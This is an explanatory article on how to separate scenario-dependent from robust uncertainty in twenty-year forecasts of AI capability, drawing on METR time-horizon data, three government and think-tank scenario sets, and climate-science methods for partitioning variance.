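# Robust and scenario-dependent uncertainty in twenty-year forecasts of AI capability

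## What a twenty-year AI forecast contains and what "robust" can mean

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction, usually with probabilities, of what AI systems will be able to do at some future date. Forecasters derive it from assumptions about how much companies will spend on computing hardware, how fast researchers will improve their methods and what governments will allow. A stated set of such assumptions is a scenario, and a forecast that assumes a particular scenario is a conditional forecast. Forecasts that reach the mid-2040s are rare. Most published work stops at 2030 or 2035, or predicts when some milestone will be reached, so a writer describing 2046 usually has to extend someone else's result and should say so.

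Twenty-year AI forecasts predict inputs (training compute and spending), measures of capability (benchmark scores and the time horizon) and the dates of milestones. These are linked because spending buys compute, compute and better methods produce capability, and a milestone is a level of capability that forecasters choose in advance.

### Inputs and effective compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is among the easier things to project. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware.

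Better methods also let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which they reduce the number needed. If C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year, then A × C is effective compute, the compute that a developer with base-year methods would have needed for the same result. Thomas Kwa gives growth rates for both factors in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. Together, those rates make effective compute grow thirteenfold a year.

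Forecasters can project C from investment. For A they need an account of how research turns into better methods, and the standard one is this equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is research input, which combines researchers' work with the computing power they use for experiments. The exponent λ gives the returns to more research input. Doubling the input doubles progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 at λ = 0.8, as one would expect if some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's percentage growth is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If β were zero, constant research input would improve A by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from a given input, so research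 input has to keep growing to maintain the pace.

Kwa writes S where the equation above has A, and splits research input into labour and compute, with exponents that sum to between 0.8 and 1. That sum plays the part of λ. He puts β between 0.3 and 1. These ranges may look modest, but they matter a great deal over twenty years. If research input grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Suppose that input grows 10 per cent a year for twenty years along such a path. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, efficiency rises about 4.6-fold. With λ = 1 and β = 0.3, it rises about 575-fold, from the same effort. (E can also depend on A, once AI systems do part of the research.)

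### Capability measures and where they stand in late 2026

Effective compute is still an input. To measure what a model can do, researchers have mostly used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks are poorly suited to long forecasts because models soon solve nearly everything on a given test and scores level off. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concludes that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the systems of 2035, because tests hard enough for those systems do not exist yet.

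The time horizon is an attempt to avoid this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For a minority of tasks, it uses estimates instead. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's probability of success, which falls from near 100 per cent on short tasks to near zero on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

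The contractors come to each task without context, much as a new hire would, and the tasks have success criteria that software can check. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for eight hours or do an experienced employee's day of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

By 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),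 which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For instance, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

Data from everyday work inside AI companies give lower estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the rate at which agents complete two- to four-hour research tasks on their own rises from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success and finds that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These multiples are uncertain because Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure himself and derives the benchmark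 horizons by converting a general capability index into hours. Still, METR's own work gives reason to expect a large gap, since it found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that the true acceleration could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

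### Milestone dates

A milestone forecast estimates the year in which a given capability will arrive. People who simulate AI progress often use the automated coder as their milestone, meaning an AI system able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. Surveys tend to ask about broader capabilities. Sarma and colleagues cite a large expert survey with a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Such a date can also be read as a forecast for a given year, since a median of 2047 implies slightly less than even odds that the milestone arrives by 2046. But a single date leaves out how the forecaster expects AI to get there. Two forecasters can agree on 2047 while one expects rapid growth in compute and slow progress in methods and the other expects the opposite. A cap on compute would then move their dates by different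 amounts.

### Two senses of scenario-independence

The phrase "independent of the scenario" can describe a robust quantity, one whose forecast changes little across all the scenarios considered. It can also refer to within-scenario uncertainty, the spread that remains in a forecast once the forecaster fixes a scenario. A robust quantity can have large or small within-scenario uncertainty, and so can a quantity that is not robust.

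The following invented examples use two scenarios for 2046, a boom in which investment keeps growing and a freeze in which governments cap training compute from 2030. An imaginary forecaster gives each range 90 per cent probability.

| Quantity in 2046 | Boom | Freeze | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's score on a school arithmetic test from 2020 | 99–100% | 99–100% | Robust and precise |
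| Best model's time horizon in coding, divided by its horizon in running a hospital ward | 2–500 | 2–500 | Robust and very uncertain |
| Largest training run, as a multiple of the largest in 2026 | 9,000–11,000 | 9–11 | Scenario-dependent and precise within each scenario |
| Best model's time horizon in legal work | 1 week–50 years | 1 hour–2 months | Scenario-dependent and very uncertain |

Learning which scenario will occur would not make the hospital ward forecast more certain, because the doubt there is about how far skill at coding carries over to other work, and it is equally large in a boom and a freeze. For the training run, it would remove nearly all the uncertainty. A forecaster who gave the two scenarios equal odds and merged them would have to report a range from about 9 to 11,000, which would hide how much the forecaster knows about each scenario. Almost all of that range is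 between-scenario uncertainty, the part of a forecast's spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur, and here that depends on one political decision. Statisticians have a variance formula that separates this part from the uncertainty within each scenario.

The two senses can lead to opposite mistakes. Someone could present the hospital ratio as well established because no scenario changes it, or dismiss compute as unpredictable because the merged range is wide.

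Robustness also depends on which scenarios are considered. If we add one in which developers give up on hospitals and train only on code, the ratio in the second row may run into the thousands. A median can also be robust when the whole forecast is not. If the range for some milestone is 2038 to 2042 in the boom and 2030 to 2070 in the freeze, with a median of 2040 in both, anyone planning for the worst case still needs to know which scenario applies.

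### Kinds of uncertainty

Scenario uncertainty is the kind familiar from most public discussion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in an equation that everyone accepts, such as the value of β, while structural uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves. Kwa assumes that AI systems approach complete automation of AI research without ever reaching it. The AI Futures Model, a simulation with 33 parameters to his eight, allows AI systems to automate all coding. This difference is structural, so better estimates of β would not resolve it. The two kinds of uncertainty can overlap. One parameter in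 the AI Futures Model governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, so its value in effect selects the shape of the curve. Kwa reports that this parameter could shift the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties cannot agree on a model, or on probabilities for the competing models.

Measurement uncertainty affects the data used in all of these models. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, redid METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure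 of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

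Definitions can matter more than any of this. The survey that gives 2047 for high-level machine intelligence gives 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, and Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. A forecaster can remove this uncertainty by stating exactly what would count as reaching the milestone. Even then, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

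Parameter, structural and measurement uncertainty normally remain even when the scenario is fixed. But whether an uncertainty falls within a scenario or between scenarios depends partly on the modeller. Bengio and colleagues treat AI-driven acceleration as one of several possible futures, whereas Kwa builds it into his equations and varies its strength. Uncertainty about acceleration would therefore count as between-scenario for Bengio and colleagues and within-scenario for Kwa, so a claim about how much of a forecast depends on the scenario means little without the list of scenarios.

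### Twenty years from a short record

METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019, so a forecast to 2046 covers a period more than two and a half times as long as the record. METR's early estimate was that the horizon doubles every seven months, but the more recent figure is about four months. Over twenty years, the horizon would double about 34 times at the slower rate and 60 times at the faster one, so the two projections would differ by a factor of about fifty million.

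A time-horizon forecast for 2046 is hard to interpret even if the trend holds perfectly, because the horizon would exceed a human working life long before then. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon that doubles every four months passes the length of a forty-year career in about four years, and one that doubles every seven months does so in about seven. After that, no person works long enough for their working time to define the task.

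An error in the level of the horizon shifts all forecast dates equally, while an error in its growth rate shifts later dates more. At a four-month doubling time, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves every date by about five months. A doubling time that is 10 per cent too short puts a twenty-year date two years too early.

Both calculations assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR did not try to fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The data cannot show whether growth will slow in the 2030s, so forecasters have to assume any slowdown. Kwa does this for compute, with yearly growth that falls from twofold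 in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The results he reports centre on the years up to 2035, and using his model for 2046 means relying mainly on that assumed slowdown.

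## How AI scenarios are built and whether they should carry probabilities

Bodies that advise governments usually describe several possible futures, each based on a different set of assumptions, rather than assuming a single pace of progress. Three recent scenario sets show how much a reader can learn from this exercise and how much depends on the choice of scenarios.

### Three current sets

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores each scenario on nine capability indicators, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human-level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Those scores stay the same through 2030 if progress stalls, but rise to 5 on seven indicators and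 4 on the two that concern robots if it accelerates.

The authors also extrapolate METR's time horizons. For coding, they start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, and each scenario has its own rule for later doublings. They count a day as 24 hours, so the table below converts their results into hours of human work. They do not extend their rules to twenty years. The last column does so, assuming the first doubling takes seven months.

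| Scenario | Rule for doublings | Coding horizon in mid-2030 | Horizon after twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more, then none | 4 hours | Unchanged |
| Progress slows | Each takes 30% longer than the last | 48 hours | About 1,400 hours |
| Progress continues | One every seven months | 576 hours | About 48 billion hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each comes 10% faster than the last | Over 730 hours | Infinite after about six years |

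Hobbs and colleagues stop at about 730 hours, one calendar month, because they assume the measure breaks down beyond that point. They call the 10 per cent in the last rule relatively arbitrary. Their accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 per cent and in 2034 with 3 per cent. The figure for a stall is already out of date, since METR's estimate for the best model had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper appeared. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper gives.

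In the four main scenarios, the authors assume that the relative pace of progress in different capabilities roughly follows its current trend. Eight variants relax this assumption. In one, AI improves at digital tasks but hardly at physical ones, and in another, its creativity and vision improve but its memory and learning progress slowly. The authors offer the whole set as a baseline for policymakers and say it is not a prediction.

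*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (2026), varies six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each is scored on a scale from 1 to 5 that covers the plausible range for 2030. Capability scores 1 in two of the five scenarios (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), 3 in two others (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy) and 5 in Take-Off.

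The method dates from the first edition, drawn up in 2023, which had five factors with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the new edition, the team made labour displacement a separate factor and rewrote all the scenarios. The new edition assumes that the UK government does nothing, so that departments can test their own plans against each scenario. The Government Office for Science wants the scenarios to be a common baseline across government.

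*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios that vary along two axes. One is the pace of progress, which is either gradual or, if driven by automated AI research, fast. The other is whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The think tank started with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. These include whether automation makes AI research at least three times as fast, whether the United States leads China by less than a year, and whether at least twenty countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement.

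Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The authors discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After comments from 20 experts, these became five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. All five start from the world as it stood around April 2025. The authors want policymakers to use the scenarios to test policies and to see which decisions lead to which future.

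### Scenarios defined by outcome and by cause

None of the three sets was designed to show which capability forecasts are robust, and the main obstacle is that their scenarios are defined by outcomes. A conditional forecast of capability is an estimate of what AI will be able to do if a given scenario occurs. If the scenario is "progress stalls", it already contains the answer. Capability therefore differs between a stall and an acceleration by definition, which makes it scenario-dependent regardless of what the forecasts add.

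A cause-defined scenario specifies spending, research productivity or law, but not the resulting capability. Suppose one scenario has a legal cap on training compute from 2030 and another has none. A forecaster must estimate capability in each, using a model or expert judgement, and the estimates may be close. If better methods made up for the missing compute in some skill, the forecast for that skill would be robust to the cap. Outcome-defined scenarios cannot show this kind of robustness because they fix capability in advance.

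The OECD scenarios are defined by their outcomes, and Hobbs and colleagues list several possible causes for each. Progress could stall because of diminishing returns to larger models, limits on compute or data, a fall in investment, or policy. They add that technical limits could stall progress while investment stays high. The scenarios therefore don't show how a fall in investment would affect capability.

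The British set has the same limitation on capability. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn because of limited compute, weak data and the limits of current architectures, and in Open Frontier because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Yet both scenarios have a capability score of 1, so their descriptions of what AI can do in 2030 are almost identical. The set is more informative about other quantities. Labour displacement scores 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier, so in the authors' judgement the number of jobs lost depends on much more than how capable AI becomes.

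The fast-or-gradual axis in the Centre's set describes an outcome, but the number of leading developers and the existence of a treaty are possible causes of faster or slower progress. The Centre removed many of the other causes that a capability forecaster would most want to vary. It classified a shortage of training data, a global recession and limits on chip supply as "upstream", meaning that they matter through their effects on other parameters. A recession, for example, would make it harder to fund large training runs and so make automated AI research less likely this decade. It is sensible to leave such causes out of scenarios about governance, but someone studying robustness needs to see their effects.

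The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its Plateau scenario, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Growth then slows at different rates. Compute grows fastest in the scenarios where capability does, but this is not evidence that one causes the other, because the Centre chose the numbers to match its stories.

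Plateau does contain one useful contrast, between two outcomes of the same training run. In 2027 a fictional company trains a model with five times as much compute as any earlier public model. In one ending, the model is only slightly better at planning, investors leave and a mild "AI winter" follows. In the other, the model is a far more reliable agent. Spending and compute are equal up to that point, so the difference comes entirely from how much capability the compute produces. If scenarios were defined by their causes and fixed only spending and law, this difference would be uncertainty within a single scenario.

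A forecast to 2046 can treat the pace of progress up to 2030 as a condition rather than as the outcome. A forecaster could ask what AI will be able to do in 2046 if progress stalls before 2030, and the answer would not be true by definition. It might even be much the same as in the other scenarios. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect slow progress until 2030 but think AI will reach the levels of the accelerating scenario in later decades. But using the scenarios this way would show only how much a slow start matters, not how spending and law affect progress.

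### Missing scenarios and missing years

A quantity can also look robust because nobody included the scenario that would change it. The Government Office for Science lists several themes that recur across most or all of its futures, and the first is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This is guaranteed by its scale, on which even the lowest capability score stands for systems substantially more capable than today's. None of its futures resembles the OECD's stall scenario, in which capabilities hardly change, and adding one that did would remove the finding.

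Another of these themes is that a few large companies will continue to dominate frontier AI. Even within the set, this is not true of every scenario. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

The Centre acknowledges some of its omissions. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) but no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered such futures unlikely. It also excluded an arms race without automated AI research. As a result of these choices, powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse in the finished set, and arms races always come with automated research.

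Fixed assumptions can have the same effect. Physical manipulation never scores higher than language in any of the OECD's four scenarios or eight variants. The four main scenarios assume that the relative pace of capabilities stays close to its current trend, and no variant has robots overtaking language models. Their agreement therefore makes the forecast that robots will lag behind chatbots look very safe without adding any evidence for it, though the forecast may well be right. Scenario discovery depends less on such early choices because it runs a model under many combinations of assumptions and only then picks out the ones that matter.

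The sets also end long before 2046. The OECD and British scenarios stop in 2030, and the Centre's compute estimates run to 2032, so a twenty-year forecast has to cover another fourteen to sixteen years without them. The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, without capability scores, and warns that outcomes become significantly more uncertain. Those outlooks suggest that the order of the scenarios could change. After Slow Burn, for instance, developers might find an architecture that depends less on scale, and institutions used to slow progress could be unprepared. The OECD rules in the table above cannot replace scenarios that reach 2046. Their results for mid-2030 already differ by a factor of more than 180, and after twenty years they range from four hours to infinity. This spread comes only from the choice of how to describe a change of pace.

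### The dispute over probabilities

All three groups decline to say how likely their scenarios are. Climate researchers have argued over the same practice. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The IPCC gave no probabilities and treated all forty as equally valid. Climate models run with these scenarios projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by the end of the century.

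In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that nobody could act sensibly on such a range. He argued that policymakers must know how likely a dangerous outcome is before they can decide how much to spend on avoiding it. Warming of 5.8 °C calls for a different response if its probability is one in three than if it is one in a thousand. If the experts who built the scenarios refuse to estimate these probabilities, people who know less will estimate them instead.

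Many of those people will give every scenario equal weight, but this is not neutral, because the probabilities depend on what they count. In the British set, Take-Off gets a probability of one in five if a reader counts scenarios and one in three if the reader counts the three capability levels. Equal weights on two quantities also produce unequal weights on their product, as Schneider pointed out for emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them. The same is true of effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency can each grow 10-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold, independently and with equal odds, three of the nine combinations give a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, while only one gives 100-fold and only one gives a million-fold. The middle outcome is then three times as likely as either extreme, even if the reader meant to favour none of them.

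Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the emissions scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain future*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Society has only one future, which will result from a long series of human choices, each dependent on earlier ones, so nobody can rerun it to count how often people choose differently.

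They also objected to treating social variables as if they could be combined at will. Low fertility rarely goes with high infant mortality, for example, so assigning probabilities to each separately would produce futures that make no sense. They feared, too, that probabilities would replace an honest admission of uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

The appeal to repeated experiments is the weakest part of this reply. A probability can also express a degree of belief, and people estimate such probabilities for single events like elections, where others can check them afterwards. Dependence between variables makes the estimates harder, but a modeller can include the correlations. The argument from choice is stronger, especially when the reader of the forecast is also the one choosing. A minister deciding whether to cap training compute gains little from hearing that a cap has a 30 per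 cent chance. She needs one forecast with the cap and one without it. The British team follows this logic when it leaves its own government's policy out of the scenarios. But Schneider's case still holds for things the British government does not control, such as American investment and the difficulty of AI research.

Climate researchers often divide the problem in this way. The IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) reports risks conditional on the level at which carbon dioxide stabilises, which depends on human decisions. In one study of stabilisation near 450 parts per million, 5 per cent of the model runs passed a threshold for the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The same passage gives another result as a share of the emissions scenarios ("more than half"), which could lead readers to treat the scenarios as a random sample, much as Schneider feared.

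AI forecasters could make the same division, but only if they define scenarios by their causes. Nobody chooses how quickly ideas get harder to find (β in the equation for algorithmic efficiency), just as nobody chooses the climate's sensitivity, so the argument from choice gives no reason to withhold probabilities from it. A legal limit on compute is a choice, so forecasters can make their forecasts conditional on it. A scenario defined only as "progress stalls" mixes the two, because the stall could come from ideas getting harder to find or from a legal limit.

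AI forecasters are split on whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The three scenario sets leave them out, in line with Grübler and Nakicenovic's view, though for somewhat different reasons. Hobbs and colleagues cite the state of the evidence and the low confidence of their experts. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside its scope and says that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered likelihoods but left them out because it wanted readers to think about each path and the decisions behind it.

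Researchers who survey experts or run simulations generally follow Schneider in attaching probabilities to their forecasts. A survey median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is a statement of probability, as are the AI Futures Model's date ranges. Karger and colleagues combine scenarios with probabilities by asking forecasters how likely they consider slow, moderate and rapid progress.

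Scenario reports tend to convey likelihoods even when their authors choose not to assign them. Hobbs and colleagues report that the performance their experts expected for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, which implies that the other two are less likely. The Centre for Future Generations uses RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven AI research tasks on which a strong reference solution scores 1. According to its documentation, Take-off, its fastest scenario, scores 1.21 at the end of 2025, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Centre's most extreme scenario therefore matched what forecasters there considered a typical outcome for that year, which readers could not have learned from the scenarios alone.

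The dispute over probabilities also affects tests for robustness. These tests compare forecasts across scenarios without weighting them, but choosing which scenarios to include already involves judging how likely they are. When the British and Centre teams discarded combinations as implausible, they in effect gave those combinations a probability close to zero.

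## Dividing uncertainty between and within scenarios

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to scenarios can use the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, to calculate how much of a forecast's uncertainty lies between the scenarios and how much lies within them. Climate scientists have long divided the uncertainty in their projections this way, and in 2026 a group of economists and forecasting researchers applied the law to a survey about AI.

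### The law of total variance

Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If Y is the outcome and S the scenario, then

V[Y] = E[V(Y|S)] + V[E(Y|S)]

The within-scenario part, E[V(Y|S)], is the average of the variances of Y in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The between-scenario part, V[E(Y|S)], measures how far the scenarios' means lie from the overall mean.

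Suppose a forecaster gives an investment boom a probability of 0.7 and a government freeze on training compute a probability of 0.3. She expects some milestone in 2032 if the boom happens, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and in 2045 if the freeze happens, with a standard deviation of 8 years.

Within scenarios: 0.7 × 4² + 0.3 × 8² = 30.4

Between scenarios: 0.7 × 0.3 × (2045 − 2032)² = 35.5

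With two scenarios, the between-scenario variance is the product of the two probabilities and the squared gap between the means. The total variance here is 65.9, so 54 per cent of it lies between scenarios. Learning which scenario will occur would remove that share on average.

The gain is smaller in years, because variance is in squared years. The standard deviation of the merged forecast is 8.1 years, and the square root of the within-scenario variance is 5.5 years. The gain also depends on which scenario the forecaster learns will happen. Her standard deviation falls to 4 years if it is the boom but only to 8 if it is the freeze, in which case her forecast also centers on a much later date.

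If she changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 but keeps her forecast within each scenario the same, the within part becomes 20.8 and the between part 15.2, and the between-scenario share falls to 42 per cent. A statement that half of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the scenario therefore means little without the scenario probabilities. Many scenario authors refuse to assign these probabilities, but they can still calculate an upper limit on the between-scenario share. In this example the share peaks at 54 per cent, when the freeze has a probability of one in three.

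The share also depends on what is being forecast. If a milestone might never arrive, its arrival date has no finite variance, so it is often easier to forecast whether it will arrive by a given year. If the two forecasts above follow bell curves, the milestone is nearly certain to arrive by 2046 in the boom and has a 55 per cent chance in the freeze. With the original weights, only 36 per cent of the variance in this yes-or-no outcome lies between scenarios.

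Units matter even more for quantities that grow by multiplication. Suppose the largest training run grows 10,000-fold in the boom and tenfold in the freeze, the two scenarios are equally likely, and each has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Then 90 per cent of the variance lies between scenarios if the forecaster measures compute in orders of magnitude, but only 15 per cent does if she measures it in operations, because the highest outcomes within the boom are so large that they account for most of the variance. Orders of magnitude suit compute and time horizons better, but either choice is legitimate, so authors need to say which they used.

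### Three sources of uncertainty in climate projections

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the variance of temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate, which would occur even if greenhouse gases stayed constant. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between climate models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. Internal variability and model uncertainty lie within scenarios, and scenario uncertainty lies between them.

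They used one run of each of 15 climate models under each of three emissions scenarios (high, medium and low), which gave 45 projections. They fitted a smooth curve to each projection from 1950 to 2099 and counted the fluctuations around the curve as internal variability. Model uncertainty was the variance between the models' curves, averaged over the three scenarios. Scenario uncertainty was the variance between the average curves for each scenario. They gave more weight to models that had reproduced the observed warming up to 2000. They weighted the three scenarios equally, although the IPCC had given them no probabilities.

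Each part's share of the uncertainty changes with lead time, the number of years between the forecast and the date it describes. Internal variability makes up 40 to 60 per cent of the uncertainty in most regions in the first decade, but it stays about the same size while the other two parts grow. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest part almost everywhere. Scenario uncertainty contributes very little for about thirty years, because the climate responds to emissions with a long delay, but by the ninth decade it dominates over much of the globe. A temperature forecast for twenty years ahead therefore depends very little on the emissions scenario.

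Hawkins and Sutton wanted to know how far research could reduce the uncertainty. Better models can reduce model uncertainty at any lead time, and better data on the current state of the oceans can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability for the first decade or so, but climate science cannot reduce the uncertainty about what people will emit. They also point out that they measured only how far predictions differ from one another. An error shared by all the models therefore does not appear in any of the three parts.

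Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, checked the method with seven models, each with 16 to 100 runs differing only in their starting conditions. They treated the runs of a single model as if each came from a different model, so any model uncertainty the method found was an error. For global temperature, the error peaked around 2020 at about 10 per cent of total uncertainty (8 to 20 per cent, depending on the model). For the British Isles, it peaked at between 10 and 50 per cent. The smooth curve follows slow natural fluctuations as well as the response to greenhouse gases, so the method counts some internal variability as disagreement between models. Using many models partly compensates for this.

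They also note that the three parts do not strictly add up, because the models tend to disagree less when emissions are low. A formula that allows for this interaction gives similar results.

The choice of models made a larger difference than this. Lehner and colleagues compared two generations of climate models at the same lead times. Averaged over the globe, scenario uncertainty made up 65 per cent of the variance in local temperature in the fourth decade with the older models and 26 per cent with the newer ones, although the range of emissions scenarios was similar. The share fell partly because the newer models differ more in how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and because their emissions scenarios begin to diverge later, in 2014 instead of 2005.

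### Counterparts in AI forecasting

Each of the three parts has a rough counterpart in AI. Scenario uncertainty corresponds to doubt about investment and policy. Model uncertainty corresponds to structural uncertainty, such as the differences between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model, and to parameter uncertainty, such as doubt about the value of β. Internal variability corresponds to chance, such as the year in which somebody happens to find a much better training method.

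Chance, however, has more lasting effects in AI than in the climate. A warm year does not make every later year warmer, so climate fluctuations soon matter little next to the trend, whereas a discovery in AI is permanent and later work builds on it. Suppose that in the first year of a forecast, chance accounts for 76 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of some capability, while the scenario and the model's parameters, which both affect the growth rate, account for 12 per cent each. If the effects of chance accumulate from year to year, their variance grows in proportion to time, while the variance due to the growth rate grows with the square of time. After twenty years, chance would account for 14 per cent and the other two for 43 per cent each. If the effects of chance faded as they do in the climate, their share would fall below 1 per cent. This calculation ignores feedback. If AI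 systems speed up AI research, the effects of early chance events may keep growing.

The long delay before emissions scenarios affect climate forecasts has no obvious equivalent in AI either. Companies can build data centres in a few years and train models in months, so a collapse in investment or a legal cap on compute could affect capability well within twenty years. The finding that scenarios hardly matter over twenty years depends on the climate's inertia, so it does not apply to AI.

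The scenario is also harder to separate from the forecast in AI than in climate science. Climate modellers take emissions as given and calculate the temperature. AI forecasters can take investment as given, but better AI attracts more investment, so a high-spending scenario may already contain an assumption about capability. Climate researchers can also tell model uncertainty from scenario uncertainty because research centres run their different models under the same emissions scenarios. To do the same, AI forecasters would have to agree on a set of spending and policy scenarios and each run all of them.

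### A survey divided by scenario and by forecaster

Surveys are another way to get the numbers, because researchers can ask many people for forecasts under the same scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports such a survey about the American economy. The final sample consists of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 people who work at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers), 401 members of the general public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3 per cent of the invited economists and AI experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those who did not, and the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

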